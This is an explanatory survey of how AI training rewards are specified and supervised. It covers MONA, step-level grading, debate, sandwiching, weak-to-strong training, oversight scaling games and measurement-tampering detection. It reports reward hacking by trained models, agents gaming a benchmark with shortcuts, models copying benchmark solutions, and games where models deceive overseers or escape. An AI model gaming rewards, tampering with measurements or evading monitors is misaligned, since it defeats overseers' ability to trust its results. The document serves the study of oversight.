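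Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. With γ = 0.9, about 35% of the total weight falls on rewards after the first ten steps, and a reward of 40,000 a hundred steps away counts for slightly more than a reward of 1 now. The horizon is measured in steps, so the span it covers depends on what a step is. A thousand steps cover a page or two of text if each step is one token, but almost three years if each step is a daily decision about a warehouse's stock.

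Developers of language models often don't discount rewards within an episode. *My FAULT* (2026), a paper on training agents, explains that GRPO, a widely used algorithm, credits every step of an attempt with the attempt's score relative to its group. In the coding example, the edit that fixed the bug gets attempt A's +0.41, and so does any pointless search that came before it. A reward therefore reaches every step of the episode, which can be long. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek let a model in training write up to 65,536 tokens per answer, so a reward could strengthen a choice made tens of thousands of tokens earlier.

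The length of the episode can still understate how far into the future the objective reaches. If the agent works for forty minutes and the company then waits ninety days to see whether anyone reverses the change, events during those ninety days can affect the reward. But if the grader waits ninety days and then reads only the original code, events during the wait have no effect on the reward. An overseer should therefore use the log of what each grader received and when to find the latest event that could have altered the reward.

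### What a short episode leaves open

A grader's expectations about the future may also affect the reward. For example, an expert may give a change a lower score because they expect it to be hard to maintain next year. No training setting would show that the reward depends on this expectation.

In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that companies already rely on such foresight. When they train a model to be harmless, the episodes may be single conversations, but they want it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb wouldn't go off for ten years. He also describes how short-term rewards could steer a long project. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but has no idea how. An AI that cares only about the reward for its next suggestion could still help, as long as the person can recognise good suggestions, because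 its best way to earn reward would be to make suggestions that do lead to the billion dollars.

If the person can't recognise good suggestions, they will get suggestions that only look good. Carlsmith considers this arrangement quite a bit safer than giving an AI a long-term goal of its own, partly because a person fooled this way ends up with plans that fail rather than plans for the AI to take power. He concedes that someone could fairly easily turn such a system into a dangerous long-term optimiser.

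Short episodes don't guarantee that the model's own aims are short-term either. If its raters care about next year, a model might learn to please them or to care about next year too, and both aims could earn the same rewards. Carlsmith thinks that using short episodes to train long-term planning makes a model more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond the episode. He also considers it a fair concern that developers may not control their models' goals well enough to build one that cares only about the short term. The settings limit which events can change the reward, but we can't tell from them what the raters had in mind or what the model came to want.

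### Grading steps or results

*Outcome supervision* rewards only the final result, while *process supervision* rewards each step. For the coding agent, outcome supervision would mean running the hidden tests at the end, and process supervision would mean scoring every search, edit and command.

A step's score may be a forecast of the final result rather than a judgement of the step itself. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes the feedback that developers collect from the kind of reward model they train on it, and a model that scores steps may have learned only from final results. A common way to score a step is to have a language model complete the partial solution many times and take the fraction of completions that reach the right answer, so seven out of ten gives a score of 0.7. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that under certain assumptions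 the best reward for a step is its advantage, which measures how much the step improves the expected final reward. A reward given immediately can therefore be based on a remote objective such as the final result.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) made the first thorough comparison of process-based and outcome-based training on a language task in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. The process-based version imitated solutions written by people, while the outcome-based version learned from its own solutions that had reached the right answer. For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model trained on final answers selected one.

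| Training | Selection | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Correct final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Correct final answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The two kinds of training produced almost equally many right answers, and the outcome-based one needed only 1 to 4 tokens of human input per problem instead of hundreds. But more of its right answers came with faulty reasoning. One solution included the statement "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct number of face masks. The size of the difference in faulty reasoning is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if only faults that both raters saw were counted, and 31.7% if faults that either saw were counted. For the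 11.4% figure, the range is 4.8% to 18.0%.

The reward model trained only on final answers assessed reasoning fairly well. Its scores agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that maths may be unusual because bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer there, whereas in other fields a model might raise users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

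*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more data. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. A reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. A solution with five steps at 0.95 each scores 0.77, and if one step drops to 0.2, the score drops to 0.16.

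Picking from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, this reward model found a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and maths exam questions, with 100 solutions each, it was right on 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting. Because the two reward models had learned from different solutions, the researchers also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, using labels from the large step-level model, and step labels still gave better results. They concluded that process supervision has a negative "alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better, although they did not know whether this would hold outside maths. They used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train a model to maximise the step scores, which would have exploited any flaws in those scores much more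 heavily.

### Why reasoning models relied on final answers

That pressure was one reason DeepSeek avoided step-level reward models when it trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model, in early 2025. The company had seen models exploit learned reward models of both kinds during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the reward models would have taken more computation and complicated the process. It used fixed rules instead, such as comparing a final answer with the known one or running a program against tests. R1-Zero's score on AIME, a difficult maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and human labels on the steps no longer seemed necessary for problems with checkable answers.

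Even here, the stated and implemented objectives differ slightly. The introduction to *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward based only on whether final answers are correct, but the paper's formula also includes an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning between the right markers. For R1, the follow-up model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the intended language. This slightly reduced performance but made the reasoning easier to read. An overseer who knew R1 only as a model trained on results would not know that its reasoning was also rewarded.

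Other teams have published examples of what goes wrong with step rewards. In *VTool-R1* (2025), researchers training a model to use image tools tried penalising incorrect tool calls, and the model stopped using tools. When they rewarded successful calls, it made calls that looked right but contributed nothing to its reasoning. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to produce "thinking" steps while avoiding attempts at a solution, because the training added up the scores of later steps. Some simple invented examples show how much depends on the way a developer combines the scores:

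| | Scores added | Lowest score | Scores multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten vague steps at 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| Three sound steps at 0.95 | 2.85 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Ten sound steps at 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Adding step scores together rewards padding, while multiplying them penalises length even when every step is sound. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a version in which each step earns the logarithm of its probability of being correct. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so this version also favours short solutions. *Stop Summation* recommends using the lowest step score, which doesn't depend on length. However, a model could still earn high scores with meaningless steps. The researchers added rewards for correct final answers to counter this, but when they also doubled the step rewards, training collapsed after 365 updates.

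Stronger models have also made it harder to label steps automatically. *Athena* (2025) reports that when a reasoning model completed the partial solutions, the method rated more than 98% of steps as correct. The model usually corrected earlier mistakes, so its success was weak evidence that the preceding step was correct.

### Step grading for agents

Step grading has returned for long agent tasks because a single result at the end gives little guidance about hundreds of actions. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) adds the final reward to the average of several judgements of each turn. For example, if the episode earns 1 and three judgements of a turn are 1, 1 and 0, that turn gets 1.67. The paper cites earlier experiments in which such combinations consistently beat final rewards alone on coding, text games and tasks in graphical interfaces. But *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026) finds that most methods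 still assign their training signal to whole trajectories.

Researchers disagree about what should judge the steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step graders are opaque and easy to game, which brings back problems that developers had removed by checking results with programs. It proposes checking steps with programs too, for example by testing whether an operation returns the declared type of data. Such a check can confirm that a function returned a date, but not that the date is right. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) uses a general-purpose model without training it for the task. It cites a benchmark on which, outside their training data, specially trained step graders did worse than ordinary prompted language models. *My FAULT* keeps the final reward as the trusted signal and limits how much credit the steps can add.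 That seems sensible while nobody has a step grader that stays reliable under heavy training.

### MONA: approval in place of later rewards

Rewarding steps doesn't make an agent short-sighted, because ordinary reinforcement learning still strengthens each step for the rewards that follow it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that link. Their method, whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, comes from Google DeepMind. The two objectives for a single action are:

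ordinary training: reward now + all later rewards, possibly discounted

MONA: reward now + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects, made without seeing what happens next. MONA sets γ to 0, so the agent can learn to plan ahead only in ways that the overseer approves of. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacks, which require at least two steps together to earn an undeserved reward.

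In the test-writing experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a short programming problem, such as deciding whether a triangle is isosceles, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote the program. A fixed language model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The share of tests the program passed carried ten times the weight of this grade.

Suppose all ten tests are correct. If they are varied and the program passes six, the total reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 = 0.7. If every test expects the answer "True", a program that always returns "True" passes all ten, and the total reward is 1.1. Ordinary training credits the easy tests with the later reward for passing them. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 0.1 in both cases, so that reward gives the model no reason to prefer easy tests.

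The models behaved accordingly in ten runs of each method. Those given ordinary training learned to write trivial tests and earned more reward than those trained with MONA, but their programs did worse on separate high-quality tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, and they believe this affected its learning in subtle ways. MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

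The camera experiment takes place on a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent is supposed to push in one box. But if it blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push in both, and the second point offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra moves. Agents with a horizon of one step and accurate approval did the intended task, while those with long horizons learned to block the camera. As the approval became less accurate, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with very inaccurate approval, some horizons were long enough for agents to do the task but too short for them to learn to block the camera.

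In this experiment, an inspector who knew the horizon could have predicted the behaviour fairly well, but such predictions do not always work. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. A short-sighted agent can also complete the first part of a hack by accident and then learn to exploit it.

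The approval has to be independent of what happens after the step. In a third experiment, a model summarized loan applications without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided on them using only the summaries. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and with MONA it did not. But the model learned to do so again when the researchers based the approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from the summary. By this standard, many step graders for agents offer little protection. Those in *OpenClaw-RL*, for example, judge each turn by what happened next. An overseer can read the log of the graders' inputs to check whether they include later events.

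In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty for mentioning nationality, so they rewarded mentioning it. The results hardly changed, so the model's behaviour gave no hint of what the reward code contained. The reversal probably had little effect because the model already tended not to mention nationality.

A model trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval perfectly predicts later rewards under that policy, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval predicts the rewards the expert would get. Real overseers predict rewards less accurately than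 either proof assumes. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised better monitoring first.

### Objections to approving each step

Critics of process-based supervision object that the overseer judges only a model's proposals, not the thinking behind them, which might go on for hours before a single proposal. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the method makes a model's thinking visible, but MONA has a narrower purpose. If an agent happens to gain access to something it shouldn't have and does better as a result, MONA doesn't reinforce the behaviour unless the overseer approved of it beforehand. Some sceptics accept that MONA achieves this.

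A more serious objection is that the model may acquire long-term aims anyway. Overseers care about the future, so a model that predicts and cares about the same future outcomes will tend to earn their approval. Its aims could then differ from theirs in an unfamiliar situation, where a correction might arrive too late. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA only removes an incentive and doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and they cite a related 2020 argument by Richard Ngo. The usual reply, that rewarding outcomes has the same problem and adds an incentive for long-term scheming, is a good reason to prefer MONA but not to consider it sufficient.

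The overseer's limited knowledge could also make the method very laborious. Suppose that after two days in a large codebase, the agent proposes reading the logs of an apparently unrelated service. This may be the right move, but an overseer who hasn't followed the work can't tell it from the many useless proposals that sound similar. To reward the right one, the overseer might have to repeat much of the agent's work. Carlsmith would reply that recognising a good step is often easier than finding it. Farquhar and colleagues add that approval can involve a lot of effort, such as running a prediction market or an entire research project, and that the agent can explain its proposals.

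Explanations carry their own risk, because a model rewarded for approval may learn to make them convincing whether or not they are true. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can make single-step hacks more likely. The experiments can't show how large the drawback would be, because they involved either two steps or a tiny grid, and no agent had time to learn things its overseer didn't know.

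### Ranking posts on social media

Social networks rank posts with formulas that have a short reach, and in 2023 Twitter, now called X, published one. A neural network predicted the probability of ten reactions from a given user to a given post, and Twitter multiplied each probability by a weight and added the results. The weights below are the published ones, and the probabilities are invented for one text post:

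| Reaction | Weight | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the post | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 |
| Reposts it | 1 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Replies | 13.5 | 3% | 0.405 |
| Replies, and the author engages with the reply | 75 | 0.5% | 0.375 |
| Opens the author's profile and likes or replies to a post | 12 | 0.5% | 0.060 |
| Opens the conversation and likes or replies to a post | 11 | 2% | 0.220 |
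| Opens the conversation and stays at least two minutes | 10 | 2% | 0.200 |
| Watches at least half of the video | 0.005 | 0% | 0 |
| Reacts negatively, for example by muting the author | −74 | 0.4% | −0.296 |
| Reports the post | −369 | 0.02% | −0.074 |
| **Total** | | | **0.96** |

A reply counts the same as 27 likes, whether it is angry or friendly. If more provocative wording doubled the chance of a reply from 3% to 6%, the score would rise by 0.405. The chance of a report would have to rise by about 0.11 percentage points to cancel this out. Twitter applied further rules and filters after this calculation, so the score alone didn't determine a post's position.

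Every item in the formula concerns something the user does soon after seeing the post. However, according to Twitter's documentation, the company periodically adjusted the weights to improve its platform metrics. If one of these metrics was, for example, how many people still use the service months later, then a more remote objective influenced the ranking through the choice of weights, and someone who read only the formula would not see it.

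In January 2026 X released code for a newer ranking system. It also adds up weighted predictions of users' reactions, with positive weights for actions such as liking and negative weights for actions such as blocking. But X left out the values of the weights, so outsiders could see which reactions count but not whether a reply is still worth 27 likes.

In early 2023, shortly before Twitter published its ranking weights, Smitha Milli and colleagues audited whether the ranking gave users what they wanted. They showed users posts the engagement-based ranking had selected for them and posts they would have seen in chronological order, and asked about each one. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Users said such posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political posts the ranking had chosen.

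The researchers also tried ranking posts by users' stated preferences. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may have reinforced echo chambers, in which people mostly see views they already share, so stated preferences are not an obviously safe replacement for engagement. They are also nearly as immediate as engagement, since people were judging individual posts rather than months of use. To measure the effect on users' long-term welfare, X or an independent auditor would have to randomly assign people to different rankings and follow them for much longer.

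## Supervising work whose results the overseer cannot check

An overseer can at least learn how a ranking affects people by following them over time. For some kinds of work, waiting doesn't help, because the overseer couldn't tell a good result from a bad one even with the complete result. A recent audit found that passing tests can be a poor sign that a program does what people asked for, so even programming, where anyone can run the tests, can be harder to check than it looks.

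### An audit of SWE-bench Pro

The benchmark SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from the history of real software projects. A model must add a feature that passes a set of new tests without breaking anything that already worked. In eight months, frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for that older benchmark, which was increasingly contaminated.

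OpenAI then audited the replacement and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents that could run the code investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Five experienced software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and no longer recommends the benchmark. The real share may be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

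Some of the faults make good work fail, because the tests require a detail that is missing from the instructions or because the instructions lead the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other faults let bad work pass, because the tests barely check the feature. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in only 4.1%.

If the engineers are right, 65.9% of the tasks are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must be passing some broken tasks, equal to at least 14.4% of the benchmark. Weak tests can explain at most 9.4 of those 14.4 points. In the remaining cases, the model met a requirement that the instructions left out or contradicted. It may have worked out the missing detail from the surrounding code, or it may have seen the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial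 Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The same faults would do more damage in tests used as a training reward. The Qwen Team's training tests also come from repairs on GitHub, and programmers usually write such tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion that the model never sees. The model would learn to guess the maintainers' choices if the tests were too strict, and to stop before the repair was complete if they were too weak. OpenAI could find these faults because experienced engineers can read a few hundred code changes and identify what is wrong. For work that no available expert can judge, a developer needs some other source of reward.

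### Debate

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, as Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Most proposals use AI to help a person judge, and then use the person's judgement as the reward. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one such method, debate, in 2018. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with a large code change:

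1. The first AI system writes the change and defends it. The second acts as a reviewer and looks for flaws.
2. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
3. The author traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer picks out one step, a call to a library, and claims that the library behaves differently.
4. The author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs another version.
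5. A human judge checks which version the live system runs and decides who is right. One side's reward is the other side's loss.

The judge has to understand only one narrow claim about the change, not all of it. An inspector could easily confirm that this training signal rewards winning the judge's verdict. Whether the verdict tends to be correct depends on whether honest debaters tend to win. The 2018 proposal included a proof that a judge with little computing power can correctly decide much harder problems this way, but the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

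Without that assumption, a dishonest debater can win by hiding a flaw where nobody can find it. Suppose the question is whether a huge number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. At least one of those claims must be false, and both debaters know it. But the honest debater can't identify a false one without factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It also arose unplanned in earlier experiments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020.

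### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what the second debater has to do. The first, the prover, still breaks its claim into subclaims. The second, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw, and only gives probabilities that the subclaims are true. The prover then picks a subclaim and states whether its probability is too low, too high or about right. That subclaim becomes the topic of the next round, and so on until the claims are small enough for a person to judge. In the last round the prover's reward is

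direction × (verdict − probability)

where the direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right", and the verdict is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if not. The estimator gets the negative of this. If the estimator gave a claim a probability of 0.7 and the prover called that too low, the prover earns 0.3 if the claim is true and loses 0.7 if it is false. Earlier rounds have smaller rewards, which depend on whether the estimator's probabilities in one round are consistent with those in the next.

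Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The main claim requires all ten to be true, so the estimator can give it a probability of zero while giving each subclaim 0.9. If the prover picks one subclaim and says 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. Its average gain is zero, so it no longer benefits from hiding the flaw.

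The guarantee that honest provers win has two main conditions. The prover must be able to answer correctly every subquestion that its argument could lead to. The argument must also be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, for some fairly small ρ. For example, suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. Reversing the majority would require overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. For a proof in which all ten steps must hold, ρ is 10. It is therefore hardest to use this method to reward long chains of reasoning in which a single error is fatal.

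If an argument isn't stable, the estimator can still defeat a dishonest prover, but honest provers may lose too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round. The scheme also assumes that the judge is right about the small claims at the end.

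The formal conditions are very strict. With ρ = 4 and five levels of subclaims, guaranteeing that more than 95% of answers are correct requires each of the two main conditions to hold for all but about 2.4 in a million questions. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/4⁶, or about 0.00024, although a single last-round reward can be as large as 1. These are worst-case figures and actual training might do better, but the paper contains proofs rather than experiments, so it doesn't show how much better. Three of the present authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint and corrected the definition of stability.

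### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test oversight methods on people, now known as sandwiching. Researchers choose questions on which a model does better than the judges but worse than experts. The judges try to reach the right answers with the model's help, and the researchers mark them against the experts' answers. Two differences matter:

gain over working alone = assisted accuracy − unaided accuracy

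gain over deferring = assisted accuracy − the model's own accuracy

The second is the harder test, because a judge who simply copies the model's answers gets the model's accuracy for free.

In the first such experiment, Bowman and colleagues had people chat with an unreliable model about general-knowledge and reading questions. These people did substantially better than either the model alone or people without its help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for the general-knowledge results. People who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well by answering when they knew the answer and copying the model when they didn't. That strategy beats both the person and the model alone, but only while people know things that the model doesn't.

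Recchia and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment on subjects that few people know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 participants answered four questions with two options each, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The participants knew that the model was usually right. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right on exactly three of the four.

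Participants answered 55% of the questions correctly on their own and 71% with the model's help, while the model alone answered 75% correctly. Assistance therefore raised their accuracy by 16 points, but they would have scored 4 points higher by always accepting the model's answer. The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and assisted participants answered 72 of those correctly, sometimes by getting the model to contradict itself. They also got roughly 100 questions wrong that the model had right.

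Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, as in a very short debate. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but the overall difference in accuracy (73% against 69%) was not statistically significant. In a second study, participants checked GPT-4's answers by searching online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Guidance from GPT-4 on how to do the research gave no overall advantage.

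The researchers also tried to get a model to use the participants' skill. They showed GPT-3.5 a participant's conversation, told it to question itself in the same way, and gave it 72 new questions on which it normally scored 75%. The best conversations raised this to 84.9%, but that was the highest score from 192 attempts on a small set of questions, so much of the improvement could be luck.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

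Other experiments replace the human judge with a weak model, which labels the training data for a stronger one. The strong model may already have learned most of what it needs in pretraining, in which case imperfect labels could be enough to show it which task to do. The usual score is the performance gap recovered (PGR). The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) names its three ingredients, which combine as

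PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the weak model's performance, "student" is the strong model's performance when trained on the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's performance when trained on correct labels instead. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.5.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports that GPT-4, trained on language tasks with labels from a GPT-2-level model, typically recovered about half the performance gap between that model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were particularly poor for reward models, the case most relevant to training signals.

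In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents work on the problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They used two small public models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. One of the agents' simpler ideas, which scored 0.68, was to train first on the half of the examples that the weak model was most confident about, then on all of them.

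The figure of 0.97 probably overstates how well the method works. The agents could submit unlimited predictions and saw the test score each time, so they were optimising against the test. They also looked for shortcuts. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the weak teacher. In coding, one ran the programs to get the right labels. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

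Results on other tasks are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was about twice the human-tuned result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, found no significant improvement. Anthropic's summary says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it used one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may not have been tested on Sonnet 4.

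Sandwiching and weak-to-strong experiments both need an answer key. Recchia and colleagues needed one to calculate that 71%, and researchers need one to measure the ceiling in the PGR. They can therefore run these tests only on questions people can already answer, as a proxy for questions people can't. Anthropic acknowledges this, writing that the weak model stands in for humans and the strong model for future systems much smarter than humans.

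The proxy could fail in at least two ways. A strong model may find it easier to ignore a small model's mistakes than human mistakes, which it has seen many times in its training text. The strong model in these experiments also has no incentive to mislead its teacher, while a model rewarded for a judge's approval might have one.

### How success falls as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, gave the overseen model a reason to mislead. They had language models of many ability levels play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping. Each model received one rating as an overseer and one as an opponent, on the Elo scale used in chess:

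chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

The overseer has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with the same rating, and a 1/11 chance, or about 9%, against one rated 400 points higher. The researchers plotted these ratings against general ability, measured by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots answered better. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until it can play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once it plays perfectly.

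They also calculated what would happen if overseers worked in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The chain succeeds only if the overseer wins at every step. Suppose the gap in general ability is 800 points, skill at the game rises point for point with ability, and the rules give the overseer an advantage worth 600 points. In a single step, the opponent is 200 points ahead and the overseer wins 24% of the time. In four steps of 200, the overseer is 400 points ahead at each step and wins 91% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.91⁴, or about 68%. If the rules favour the opponent, one step is best, because each extra step only adds another chance to fail.

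For each game, the researchers used the fitted lines to find the best number of steps and estimate the success rate at a gap of 400 points:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the hidden enemy among them by talking and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
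| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Success falls further as the gap grows. Debate's 51.7% is the highest rate in the table, but it is hardly any oversight, since random guessing would be right half the time. The slopes, which show how performance changes with capability, are more encouraging. More capable judges did better at debate on one set of questions, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents gained more from their ability than overseers did, but mainly because more of their hidden faults worked. Among the faults that worked, those from stronger models were no harder to spot.

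These percentages are not reliable forecasts for real systems. The researchers played only single steps, so they calculated the results for chains by treating each link as independent. They also told the models to deceive, and a model that became deceptive through training might behave differently. The direction of the result is more certain than the numbers. In all four games, an overseer who falls further behind does worse or ends up guessing.

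### Detecting altered measurements

An overseer who can't judge the work may still be able to measure its effects. Suppose the coding agent's overseer relies on test results, a crash monitor and an error log. All three look good if the agent repairs the bug, but also if it changes the software that produces them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four sets of examples for testing whether a detector can tell these cases apart.

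Each set has a trusted part and a larger untrusted part. Cases in the trusted part are simple enough for people to be sure that nobody altered the readings. For the untrusted part, the detector's trainers have only the readings. An untrusted case where every reading is good may be a *real positive*, in which the desired outcome happened, or a *fake positive*, in which it didn't. The detector's score is the probability that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For example, if it rates two real positives 0.9 and 0.6 and two fake ones 0.7 and 0.2, it orders three of the four real-fake pairs correctly and scores 0.75.

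The simplest set consists of short programs about a diamond in a vault. One part of each program tries to steal the diamond and another tries to protect it. Three readings report the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description of the contents. In one fake positive, the stealing code replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, after other code has faked the shine reading and the description. The readings are always correct on trusted cases, so a detector trained only on those cases could learn to predict the readings instead of whether the diamond is still there, much as the agent in the video game learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

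Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the readings, then looked for signs of tampering in its activations. In one method, they used cases where the readings were inconsistent. If two are good and one is bad, for example, someone may have tampered and missed a sensor. They trained a small classifier to separate these cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where all the readings were good. In another method, they trained a classifier to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives would look stranger than real ones.

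| Examples | What the readings stand for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still there | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories written by GPT-4 | Whether an AI meets its profit target or only fools the auditor | Looking for failed tampering worked best, but was far from perfect |
| Altered texts | Whether a text met a certain condition | Looking for failed tampering beat the baselines, but fell well short of a detector trained on the true answers |
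| Program correctness | Whether a program is right, given its test results | No method clearly beat the baselines |

The paper describes the diamond results inconsistently. In one place it reports that no method came close to a detector trained on the true answers, and in others that the best methods nearly matched it. On the stories, some detectors trained on trusted cases did worse than guessing because they rated fake positives above real ones.

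The failure on program correctness matters most for the coding agent. A typical fake positive is a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first, and passes because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The trusted cases were functions of at most four lines, and the language model was poor at predicting test results. The examples also contain no failed attempts at tampering for a detector to learn from. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether the failure came from a real weakness in their methods or from unrealistic examples.

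No model in these experiments tried to evade the detector, either. Beigi and colleagues trained an Auditor against a Hacker that does try to evade it, but what the Auditor learned from flattery or padding carried over poorly to gamed unit tests. A developer who wants to catch altered test results would therefore probably need known examples of that kind of cheating, and those are the hardest examples to collect when nobody can check the work.

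## How regulators verify training objectives

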